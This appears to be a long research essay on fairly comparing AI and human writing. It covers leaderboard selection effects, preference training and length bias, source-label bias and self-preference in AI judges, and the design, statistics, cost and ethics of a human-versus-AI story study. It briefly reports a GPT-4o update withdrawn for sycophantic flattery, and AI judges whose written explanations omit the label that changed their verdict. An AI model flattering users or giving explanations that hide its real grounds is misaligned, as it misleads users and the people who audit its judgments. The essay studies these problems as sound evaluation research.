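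Both sides are partly right, because the top-rated of several versions can lead through both chance and real differences. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average, but that error disappears if LMArena rates the released model from new votes only. If LMArena's voters really do prefer some versions to others, the best one keeps its lead. That lead reflects only those voters' preferences, and a company that can test 27 versions will gain more from it than one that tests a single version.

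In April 2025, Meta advertised second place on LMArena for an experimental version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and wrote long answers full of emojis. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference between the two versions clearer, and changed its own rules.

### Training and testing on the same choices

Developers also use votes between pairs of answers to train models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked several answers to each request. The researchers then trained a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score *r*, to predict these choices:

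P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / [1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))]

Finally, they adjusted the language model so that its answers got high scores. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The equation is the leaderboard's formula on a different scale, with one unit of reward equal to 400 / ln 10, or about 174, rating points. The reward model scores single answers, whereas a leaderboard gives each model one rating, but both estimate how likely people are to choose one answer over another.

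A blind test with raters like those contractors therefore measures something close to what the training aimed for. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was based on, about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. Such a small model can hardly have known more than GPT-3, so it must have won by answering in a way people liked, which includes doing what they asked. New contractors, whose choices had played no part in the training, preferred InstructGPT about as strongly, so the model had learned more than the quirks of 40 people. But OpenAI had recruited the new contractors in a similar way, so they may have shared the first group's tastes.

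Singh and colleagues tested whether training on data from the LMArena leaderboard improves a model's results on LMArena questions. They trained a small model on different mixtures of data and measured its win rate on those questions, with an AI model as judge. The win rate was 23.5% without LMArena data and 49.9% when such data made up 70% of the mixture. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't improve, so there was no sign that the model knew more. The big companies also had far more LMArena data than others. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it.

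Raters' weaknesses can enter a model through training on their preferences. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that much of the improvement from RLHF in their experiments came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the gain. If the raters in a later test also like long answers, the model will appear to have improved.

The circularity gives AI an easily overlooked advantage over people. A poet in a blind test has usually not studied thousands of choices by similar readers, while the model has in effect been trained on them. This advantage also fits the MFA experiment, in which lay readers liked prompted AI prose far more than trained writers did. GDPval is less exposed to the problem because its graders are professionals who check the work against a detailed request. That protection may weaken, since the tasks are public and developers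 also hire professionals to help train models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra had "targeted training for professional environments".

A model trained to produce what raters prefer can still win because its work is better, just as a student who practises what a driving examiner looks for usually becomes a better driver. A win can mislead when raters' choices don't match the quality that matters.

### Effects on originality

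Training a model on human preferences might make its work less original, since several experiments have found that it makes the output less varied. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models better at handling new kinds of request, but their answers to any one request were much more alike than those of models trained only on example answers.

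The effect can extend to essays people write with a model's help. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3 or with InstructGPT. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more similar to one another than essays written alone, but those written with GPT-3 were not. The added similarity came from InstructGPT's text, since the parts people wrote themselves were no less varied. InstructGPT differed from GPT-3 in more than its preference training, however, so RLHF may not account for all of the effect.

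*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared models on writing poems and on simpler tasks such as picking random numbers. Base models, which haven't gone through the later stages of training, did better on originality, while aligned models, which have, tended to write more pleasant poems. Readers choosing between two poems may well pick the more pleasant one, in which case a preference test favors the training that made the poems less original.

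A pairwise test is badly suited to detecting a loss of variety. If a model answered every request for a poem about autumn with the same excellent poem, each rater would see it once and be impressed, so the model's win rate would stay high even if a million people received that poem. Detecting the repetition requires comparing many outputs from the same model.

The training may suppress variety without destroying it. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the loss of variety to raters, who tend to choose the more familiar of two texts even when both are equally correct. In its tests, asking models for several answers at once, each with its probability, made their creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for a single answer. A study that asks for one answer at a time may therefore underestimate how varied a model's writing can be, although most users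 also prompt models that way.

### Pleasing ordinary users

Defenders of preference training usually argue that the people choosing between answers are the people the product is for. Someone who wants a birthday poem or a clear explanation of a pension rule is the best judge of whether the answer helped, and has no reason to care if a novelist finds the poem trite. On this view, a leaderboard fairly measures how well a model serves its voters, and training on their choices is no more suspicious than a restaurant changing its menu based on what customers order. Critics who want models to satisfy experts would have to explain whose expertise should count, since experts disagree too.

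The defence works best when users can tell whether an answer was good. It is weaker for a confident but wrong answer about a drug, because the reader may like the answer and never learn that it was wrong. Users can also like a response at the time even though it serves them badly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after four days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, users in a trial had seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

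## AI models as judges of labelled work

AI models now do much of the judging that people used to do. Artificial Analysis uses them to grade GDPval-AA, and Haverals and Martin cite studies in which models score creative writing, grade student essays, screen job applications and review code. The main reason is the cost of human judges' time. A professional needed more than an hour for each comparison in OpenAI's GDPval, while a model takes seconds. But source labels affect models too, so an automated test can have the same bias as a human panel, or a larger one.

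### Labels on literary passages

Haverals and Martin gave their Queneau test to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini. The models did the same task as the human readers, but also gave a short reason for each choice. GPT-4 was not among the judges, because it had written the AI passages.

Without labels, the models split almost evenly. Reversing the labels changed the models' rate of choosing GPT-4's passage by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people. All 13 models were more sensitive to the labels than people were on average.

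Haverals and Martin checked that the models weren't just responding to Queneau's name by repeating the test with neutral labels, and again with labels that favoured the AI, "an award-winning AI" against "a human". In a second study, the 13 models and GPT-4 each wrote all 30 exercises, and all 14 then judged the 420 texts against Queneau's.

| Test | Chose AI text, no labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Label effect (points) |
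|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models, original labels | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| Neutral labels | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 |
| Flattering AI label | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 |
| 14 models judging one another's texts | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 |

Haverals and Martin call the effects in the two repeats comparable to the original, but the effect was about a third smaller with neutral labels and more than 40% smaller with the flattering label. The models still favoured whatever carried the human label, even when the rival was supposedly by a prize-winner. People didn't see the neutral labels, so it is unclear whether, without the famous names, models would still be 2.5 times as sensitive as people.

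The label effect in the second study averaged 25.8 points but varied widely among judges. It averaged 54.8 points for Cohere's Command R model and was slightly negative for some combinations of judge and writer.

The models' stated reasons changed along with their choices. In the second study, swapping the labels changed which text the models chose in 32.5% of 5,846 paired judgments. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented words, such as "astrohelicoptering", under the human label and called them excessive under the AI label. When a model discussed vocabulary under both sets of labels, it reversed its argument 31% of the time, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity.

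*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that AI judges favoured work attributed to an expert over work attributed to an ordinary person, and ranked work attributed to a language model lowest. The judges hardly ever mentioned the source in their explanations, even when it had changed the verdict, so reading those explanations is a poor way to check for label bias.

Haverals and Martin suggest that training on human preferences teaches models to defer to people, and that models have absorbed much criticism of AI writing from their training text. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments don't test them. Comparing models before and after preference training would be a first step toward doing so.

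### Labels on faulty arguments

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found almost the opposite. They asked 505 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, how logically accurate the reasoning was in comments on news articles. Each person rated 32 comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a slippery slope or a hasty generalisation. Four groups were each told a different source for all the comments: a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. A fifth group got no information about the source. In fact, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

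GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments with the same labels and scale.

| Judge | Faulty, human label | Faulty, AI label | Sound, human label | Sound, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.35 | 2.53 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.83 | 2.58 | 3.50 | 3.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.41 | 2.29 | 3.67 | 3.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.22 | 2.18 | 3.00 | 2.67 |

People rated faulty comments 0.82 points higher under the human label than under the AI label. The group without a label rated them 2.40, about the same as the AI-label group, so the gap seems to come from the human label raising ratings rather than the AI label lowering them. This is surprising, because readers would normally assume that a person wrote an unlabelled news comment. People in the two groups whose label put the human first also finished about three minutes sooner, which may mean they checked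 the reasoning less carefully.

Nahar and colleagues conclude that the labels largely didn't affect the models, since no two labels differed significantly for any model after correction for multiple comparisons. But the label had a significant effect overall, and every model rated both kinds of comment lower under the AI label. The same happened when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step or to act as experts in logic, so the human label got the higher average in all 18 comparisons (three models, three prompts and two kinds of comment). These comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same comments, but such a consistent pattern would be unlikely if labels had no effect.

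The models therefore seem to have applied a small label penalty. It averaged 0.27 points for sound comments, while people showed none. The finding that labels sway people more than models applies only to the faulty arguments.

### What could explain the conflict

In the Queneau test, a judge chose between two passages with opposite labels, while Nahar and colleagues' judges rated one comment at a time from 1 to 5. The bell-curve model used earlier for win rates puts both results on roughly the same scale, if we assume those ratings had a standard deviation of about one point.

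| Effect of one change of label (standard deviations) | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Queneau test, original labels | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Queneau test, neutral labels | not tested | 0.42 |
| Faulty comments | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Sound comments | −0.04 | 0.27 |

The conflict remains after this conversion, so the mathematical difference between choices and ratings can't fully explain it. Seeing both labels side by side may also make the source more noticeable, and the conversion can't correct for that.

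Label wording explains part of the difference between the models' results. Nahar and colleagues' labels named no author or AI system, so they resemble the neutral labels in the Queneau test, which had a smaller effect on the models.

The models were also newer on the whole, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was used in both studies. The labels on Queneau's exercises affected its judgments more than people's, yet its ratings of the comments differed by only 0.12 and 0.21 points. The choice of models therefore can't be the only reason the two studies' results differed.

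The task is the most likely reason. Judges may rely on a label when they can't easily check the work themselves. Many people find fallacies hard to spot, and the models rated the faulty comments lower than people did. In the exercise that bans the letter "e", people can check the text by looking for the letter, and a human label didn't make them more likely to choose GPT-4's faulty version. Language models, however, are known to be bad at tasks that involve individual letters. They chose the faulty version 29% of the time with true labels and 64% with reversed ones. GPT-4o Mini's justification for its choice included the false claim that the text left out the letter "e".

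Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Label Effects* that both people and AI judges trusted the same information more when it had a human label. This explanation fits that result too, since trustworthiness is hard to check from a text alone. But it doesn't explain why labels had no effect on people's ratings of sound comments, which should also be hard to judge for anyone who struggles with fallacies. To settle the question, researchers would have to give the same people and models both tasks, with the same labels and kind of rating.

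### Self-preference

An AI judge can be biased even when the work has no label, because models tend to favour their own output over equally good work by others. This is called self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of it in all the models it tested, which handle both images and text. Some also favoured output from closely related models. When a model based on Alibaba's Qwen judged a different Qwen-based model, it showed this preference in nine of 12 pairings.

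The size of a model's bias towards its own answers is hard to measure, because a model that writes the best answers should rate them highest. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives the example of a model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model, and is always correct. Much of the preference measured by raw figures, such as those in *UDA* (2025), which range from −38% to +90% for different judges on one set of questions, may therefore be deserved.

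*Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two with a "gold" score, an outside estimate of an answer's real quality:

self-preference = judge's score for its own answer − gold score for that answer

Suppose a judge gives its own answer 8 and a rival's answer 6, and the gold score for the judge's answer is 7.5. Only half a point of the two-point gap is self-preference bias.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided differences in writing style by having models select story elements from a list. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each repeatedly chose 20 elements from 200, then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing their source. Seven models gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly.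 The average self-preference fell to almost zero after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two models that gave nearly everything the same scores.

The researchers then told the judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". The judges gave scores 0.43 points higher on average with the first label, whether or not the label was true. In a follow-up with full research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

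Chae and colleagues conclude that much of the self-preference in earlier studies may be a measurement error. Their experiment can't rule out real self-preference when models judge prose, though, because a list of ready-made story elements contains none of the phrasing that might let a model recognise its own writing or find it familiar.

Self-preference and a label penalty can push a result in opposite directions. Suppose an AI story and a human story are equally good, and a judge from the AI writer's model family favours the AI story's familiar prose by 0.4 standard deviations. Suppose also that true labels shift any AI judge by 0.4 standard deviations towards the human story, about as much as the neutral labels did in the Queneau test.

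| Judge | AI's win rate, no labels | AI's win rate, true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same family as the AI writer | 61% | 50% |
| Different family | 50% | 39% |

The correct answer is 50%. The related judge reaches it only with labels, because its two biases then cancel out. There is some evidence that these biases oppose each other in practice. *UDA* reports that large models favour their own answers when these are anonymous, but less so when the real model names are shown. Showing the names had the reverse effect on smaller models.

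In the unlabelled Queneau test, the 13 models chose GPT-4's passages slightly less often than people did, so models don't necessarily favour AI prose in general.

### Checking an AI judge

Anyone who uses an AI judge should first remove source cues from all of its input, including bylines, model names, file properties and phrases in the instructions such as "the AI's answer". Some systems add a cue by design, for example when a model reviews a draft that the prompt describes as its own.

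The texts will still have recognisable styles, so the researcher should use a judge from a different model family than the writers, or judges from several families. If the source has to stay visible, the researcher can measure its effect by repeating a sample of judgments with the labels reversed. This is easier with models than with people, because a model can judge the same pair again in a separate request that doesn't include its first answer.

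The judge's verdicts also need checking against people's. Haverals and Martin did this when they used three AI models to sort the thousands of explanations by type of argument. Two researchers had separately sorted 98 pairs of explanations by hand. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' agreement with the researchers was 0.97 for arguments about vocabulary but only 0.53 for arguments about whether a voice sounded natural, a difference that a single average would have hidden. The researchers also often disagreed with each other about the second kind.

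A report should also identify the human panel, because "agrees with human raters" can mean different things depending on who the raters were. In the MFA experiment, lay readers rated prompted AI prose higher on quality, while experts reached the opposite verdict. An AI judge that reproduced the lay readers' choices could accurately be described as matching human judgment, even though it would disagree with the experts.

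What counts as good agreement also depends on the panel. In that experiment, two lay readers agreed on about 55% of pairs, and two experts on about 77%. An AI judge that agreed with individual raters 60% of the time would do better than a typical lay reader if the raters were lay readers, but much worse than a typical expert if they were experts.

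## How to design and report a fair comparison

Suppose a company claims that its model writes better short stories than professional authors. Testing this claim requires many stories and human raters, because researchers can only check an AI judge's verdicts against those of people. In this invented study, researchers write 60 briefs, such as "someone returns a borrowed object after 30 years". For each brief, one professional author, one amateur and the model each write a story of about 1,000 words. Raters compare the model's story with either the professional's or the amateur's, which gives 120 pairs.

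### The writers and the model

"Professional author" needs a definition that recruiters can check, such as someone who has sold at least three short stories to paying magazines in the past five years. The researchers list everyone who qualifies from the contents pages of a fixed set of magazines, then invite people at random until 60 accept. They should publish how many people refused, because authors who dislike AI may decline, and if the best authors are also the busiest, the 60 who accept may be weaker than the profession as a whole.

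The amateurs write fiction regularly but have never sold any. Their stories show how much the comparison class matters and provide a check on the raters. Some raters compare the professionals' stories with the amateurs'. If those raters don't prefer the professionals' stories, a model's win over professionals with the same panel is only weak evidence about professional skill.

All the writers get two weeks, the same pay and a description of the people who will judge the stories. A bonus for the stories that win most often would reward the writers for roughly the same thing that training on people's choices rewards in a model. The writers agree not to use AI, and the researchers run the finished stories through a detector.

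The researchers choose the model version, settings and prompt in advance, and test the prompt only on briefs that are not part of the comparison. Human writers discard drafts, so the model may write five drafts and pick one itself. No person picks for it, because choosing the best of several outputs can raise the win rate considerably. Both writers and models have to shorten any story that exceeds the length limit.

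### Panels and labels

The lay panel has 1,680 people who read fiction for pleasure. The expert panel has 105 fiction editors and writing teachers, none of whom wrote for the study, which avoids the conflict of interest in the MFA experiment. The researchers randomly pick 240 lay readers and 15 experts to compare the professionals' stories with the amateurs'. They randomly divide the rest of each panel into three equal groups: one rates blind, one sees true labels and one sees reversed labels.

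Each rater stays in one group and never reads a story twice, because people who see a text under two labels can work out what the experiment is about. Haverals and Martin kept their groups separate for the same reason. The instructions for their blind group did not mention AI. They also randomised which passage appeared on the left and limited each person to five pairs to prevent fatigue. In the invented study, lay readers judge five pairs each and experts judge 20, spread over several days.

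The labels are "Written by a person" and "Written by an AI model", without names, because a famous author's reputation could add to the label effect.

Raters have to answer "Which is the better story?" by choosing one. This avoids arguments about how to count ties, although it makes raters with no preference choose at random. Raters also answer a separate question about which story they enjoyed more. They guess who or what wrote each story only after judging all their pairs.

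To catch raters who don't read carefully, Läubli and colleagues added translations with most of the words in random order, and replaced one rater who did poorly on them. A story with its middle paragraphs shuffled would serve the same purpose in a comparison of stories.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers publish their main question, their analysis plan and the result that would count against the claim. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a general framework for AI evaluations, also recommends this kind of preregistration.

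### The statistical model

A logistic model predicts the log-odds of a choice, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability that a rater chooses the AI's story. Log-odds of 0 mean an even split. For rater i, AI story j and human story k,

log-odds = β₀ + β₁C + β₂L + β₃E + β₄CL + β₅CE + β₆LE + uᵢ + aⱼ + hₖ

| Term | Coding | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | | The AI's result against professionals, with lay readers and no labels |
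| β₁C | C = 0 for professionals, 1 for amateurs | How much better the AI does against amateurs |
| β₂L | L = −½ for true labels, 0 for none, ½ for reversed | The full change from true to reversed labels |
| β₃E | E = 0 for lay readers, 1 for experts | How far experts differ from lay readers |
| β₄CL | | Whether labels matter more against one class of writer |
| β₅CE | | Whether experts see a bigger gap between professionals and amateurs than lay readers do |
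| β₆LE | | Whether experts react to labels more than lay readers do |
| uᵢ | Random effect | One rater's general leaning towards or away from the AI's stories |
| aⱼ | Random effect | How well one AI story does compared with the model's others |
| hₖ | Random effect | The same for one human story (a strong one lowers the log-odds) |

Rough values from earlier sections show how the terms combine. In the MFA experiment, lay readers chose prompted AI on quality 57.4% of the time, which gives β₀ = 0.30. Experts chose it 27.3% of the time, which gives β₃ = −1.28. The Queneau test's change from 47.8% to 61.5% gives β₂ = 0.56. If the interactions and random effects are zero, the log-odds for an expert who sees true labels are 0.30 − 1.28 − 0.28 = −1.26, or a 22% chance of choosing the AI. For a lay reader who sees true labels, the log-odds are 0.02, or about a 50% chance.

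The coding of L assumes that true labels hurt the AI as much as reversed labels help it. That fits the Queneau results, but the researchers should also run a version of the model with a separate term for each labelled group. Experts and lay readers may also like different stories, in which case each story needs a separate random effect for each panel.

A random effect treats the raters or stories in a study as a sample from a larger set. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), the sample doesn't have to be strictly random, as long as the researcher could have used other stimuli (the words, pictures or texts that participants respond to). Without random effects for stories, the model can only support conclusions about the stories in the study.

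Random effects usually make results look less certain. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that tracking each rater's behaviour across items raised p-values. In one dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

### Why the number of stories matters

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades, but *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) reports that researchers seldom take it into account. Adding participants doesn't solve it. If the analysis ignores differences between stimuli, more participants make false positives more common. Even when the analysis accounts for those differences, the number of stimuli limits what a study can detect, however many participants it has (*Power contours*, 2019).

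Suppose the AI's share of choices varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With J pairs and n raters per pair, the standard error of its average share is about

SE = √[15² / J + 50² / (J × n)]

The 50 is the standard deviation, in points, of a single choice when the vote is close to even. The formula leaves out differences between raters, which matter little in a large panel. With five pairs, the first part alone gives 15 / √5 = 6.7 points, no matter how many people vote.

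| Pairs | 20 raters per pair | 100 raters per pair | 1,000 raters per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

A study with five pairs and 1,000 raters per pair collects 5,000 choices, but its standard error is nearly three times as large as that of a study with 60 pairs and 20 raters per pair, which collects only 1,200.

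The 15-point figure is realistic. In the MFA experiment, fine-tuned AI won between 58% and 77% of the quality choices for the middle half of the 30 authors, which implies a standard deviation of about 14 points across authors. Removing the chance variation that comes from having only 72 choices per author leaves about 13 points. Individual pairs probably vary more, because each author's figure averages three pairs.

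So many people took the New York Times quiz that the margin of error from voting is at most about a third of a percentage point. But Claude's results on the five pairs give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 61% for its average against passages like these. The quiz therefore can't show whether Claude or the human writers would win with a new set of passages.

Small sets of works can give a clear answer if the difference is large. In Porter and Machery's rating experiment, all five of ChatGPT's poems scored higher than all five by poets. If scores were unrelated to the source, a complete separation in either direction would happen 2 times in 252, or 0.8% of the time. Sears and Weisberg used three ChatGPT stories and three human ones. Even if all three ChatGPT stories had beaten all three human ones, the same calculation would give 2 in 20, or 10%, so by this test their study couldn't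 have established that ChatGPT's stories are better in general, despite its 1,682 participants.

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disagrees with the usual advice to use dozens of stimuli, arguing that five to ten can be more than enough if researchers choose them carefully to rule out other explanations. This argument works well for experiments on labels, where the same story appears under both labels and so acts as its own control. It doesn't work for a claim about professional authors, because that claim also covers stories that weren't in the study.

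Simonsohn also recommends plotting the result for every stimulus, which would improve any of these studies. He re-analysed one experiment on whether people think it acceptable to reveal someone's secret, and nearly half of its 20 scenarios didn't show the effect seen in the average. A similar check is to leave out one work at a time. When Haverals and Martin did this with their 30 styles, AI models remained between 2.3 and 2.7 times as sensitive to labels as people were.

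Researchers have reached different conclusions about how to divide a fixed budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating twice as many documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that fewer items with more ratings each can sometimes be more reproducible. Both are about comparing AI models, where a new item costs little. In a comparison with authors, every new pair requires another human story, so the best number of raters per pair is

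n = (50 / 15) × √(cost of a pair / cost of one choice)

If a story costs $250 and a lay reader's choice costs $2.50, the best number is about 33. When three label groups share the stories, each group's share of each story's cost is $83, and the best number falls to about 19. The invented study therefore uses 20.

### Reporting rules from other fields

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out reporting criteria for tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. A developer who compares a model with people has to report how many took part, their qualifications and scores, how much time they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, the developer also has to describe how participants were recruited and motivated, how long they actually spent and any differences between the human and AI tests. A developer without a human baseline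 has to explain why and offer another point of comparison.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added human expert scores to the results in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models on six tests. Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. But on one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version than the model, the kind of difference that the STREAM criteria require developers to disclose.

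These baseline criteria apply almost unchanged to stories and advice. Readers of the Reddit study, for example, need to know that the doctors were unpaid volunteers. The rule about human scores needs some adapting, because an author in a paired test is scored only against an opponent. Researchers can instead report the professionals' win rate against the amateurs.

STREAM's emphasis on a model's maximum score applies less well to fiction. One excellent story out of 60 doesn't make a model better than professional authors, whereas one dangerous answer can matter a great deal in biology. STREAM's criteria also include reporting how much human graders agree. Low agreement on a chemistry answer suggests poor grading, but on a story it may only reflect different tastes. STREAM has no criterion for source labels, which a benchmark with an answer key doesn't need.

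The 2020 paper by Läubli and colleagues ends with five recommendations for comparing human and machine translation.

| Recommendation | Stories and poems | Medical or legal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Use professional translators as raters | Use experts and lay readers, and report them separately | Use professionals to judge accuracy and clients to judge clarity |
| Judge whole documents, not sentences | Use complete stories | Include follow-up questions if the job involves them |
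| Judge fluency as well as accuracy | Ask about quality and enjoyment separately | Ask about accuracy and clarity separately |
| Don't edit the human version heavily for fluency | Give both sides the same editing | Applies fully, since editing can remove a necessary warning |
| Use texts originally written in the source language | Use new briefs, not summaries of published stories | Use real questions from patients or clients |

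The advice on raters applies least well to fiction. Läubli and colleagues found that two professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than three language-technology researchers did. A translator can spot errors that other readers miss, but lay readers are the main audience for most stories, and they aren't making a mistake when they enjoy one.

Asking raters about each quality separately is the recommendation that applies best to other kinds of work. Translators who checked single sentences for accuracy chose the machine's version about half the time, while people who judged only the fluency of the English chose it 32% of the time. Läubli and colleagues note that they used few raters, one type of text and one language pair, so the evidence supports their recommendations better as warnings than as exact rules.

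Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference, a standard that a small enough study will almost always meet. With five pairs, an AI that wins only 40% of the time would usually count as equal to humans. Researchers who want to claim parity should decide in advance how small a difference they would ignore, such as five points either way, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. Hassan and colleagues do caution that parity with one set of translations doesn't automatically extend to other subjects or languages.

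### Cost

The MFA experiment gives a rough guide to prices. Chakrabarty and colleagues put their writers' rate for a novel-length manuscript at 25 cents a word, so a 1,000-word story would cost $250. They paid lay readers about $15 an hour and experts $75 for ten judgments of quality. Reading and judging a pair of 1,000-word stories takes about ten minutes, so each lay reader's choice would cost about $2.50. Each expert's choice would cost about $17 if the fee were scaled by length.

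| Item | Number | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by professionals and amateurs | 120 | $30,000 |
| Lay choices | 8,400 | $21,000 |
| Expert choices | 2,100 | $35,000 |
| Total | | $86,000 |

The choices include the comparisons between professionals and amateurs. The total leaves out staff time and recruitment site fees. An AI company could easily afford this, but many university researchers couldn't. A version with only professional authors and blind raters would cost about $23,000 and still test the main claim. Cutting the number of professional stories from 60 to five would save another $13,750 but make the result nearly useless.

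### The ethics of false labels

Reversed labels deceive participants, so researchers need a good reason to use them. Comparing blind ratings with ratings under true labels shows how disclosure affects the AI's result without telling participants anything false. Reversed labels double the contrast and show whether the effect is symmetrical, but only a study of bias is likely to need either.

A university ethics board approved Haverals and Martin's experiment, and all participants gave informed consent. Participants can never fully consent to false labels, because a form that revealed which labels were false would ruin the experiment. Researchers often compromise by warning participants that some information may be inaccurate, then telling them the truth at the end and letting them withdraw their answers. The warning may make participants doubt the labels, which would reduce the measured effect.

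Writers also need to consent, since some raters will see their stories labelled as AI work. Putting a living author's name on an AI's story would be worse, because a participant might remember the story as that author's. False labels on advice are more dangerous because someone who thinks a doctor wrote an answer may act on it, so researchers should use invented cases and correct the label immediately.

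Telling people the truth can also upset them. After learning that they had preferred AI excerpts, many of the writers interviewed for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* tried to redefine the value of writing in terms of process and intention. The experts in the invented study also earn their living from fiction, so they should hear their results from a person who can answer questions.

### Reporting the result

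If the study finds a modest AI lead among lay readers and none among experts, a short headline could still be accurate, such as "Readers, but not editors, pick AI stories over professionals' in blind test". Reporting the full result takes a longer sentence that states the comparison class, the panel, the label condition and the criterion.

| Headline | Sentence to replace it |
|---|---|
| AI writes better stories than professional authors | Across 60 pairs of 1,000-word stories written to the same briefs, lay readers who weren't told the source judged the model's story better than one by an author with at least three recent magazine sales 58% of the time (95% confidence interval 53% to 63%), compared with 41% for editors and writing teachers (33% to 49%) and 51% for lay readers who saw true labels (46% to 56%). |
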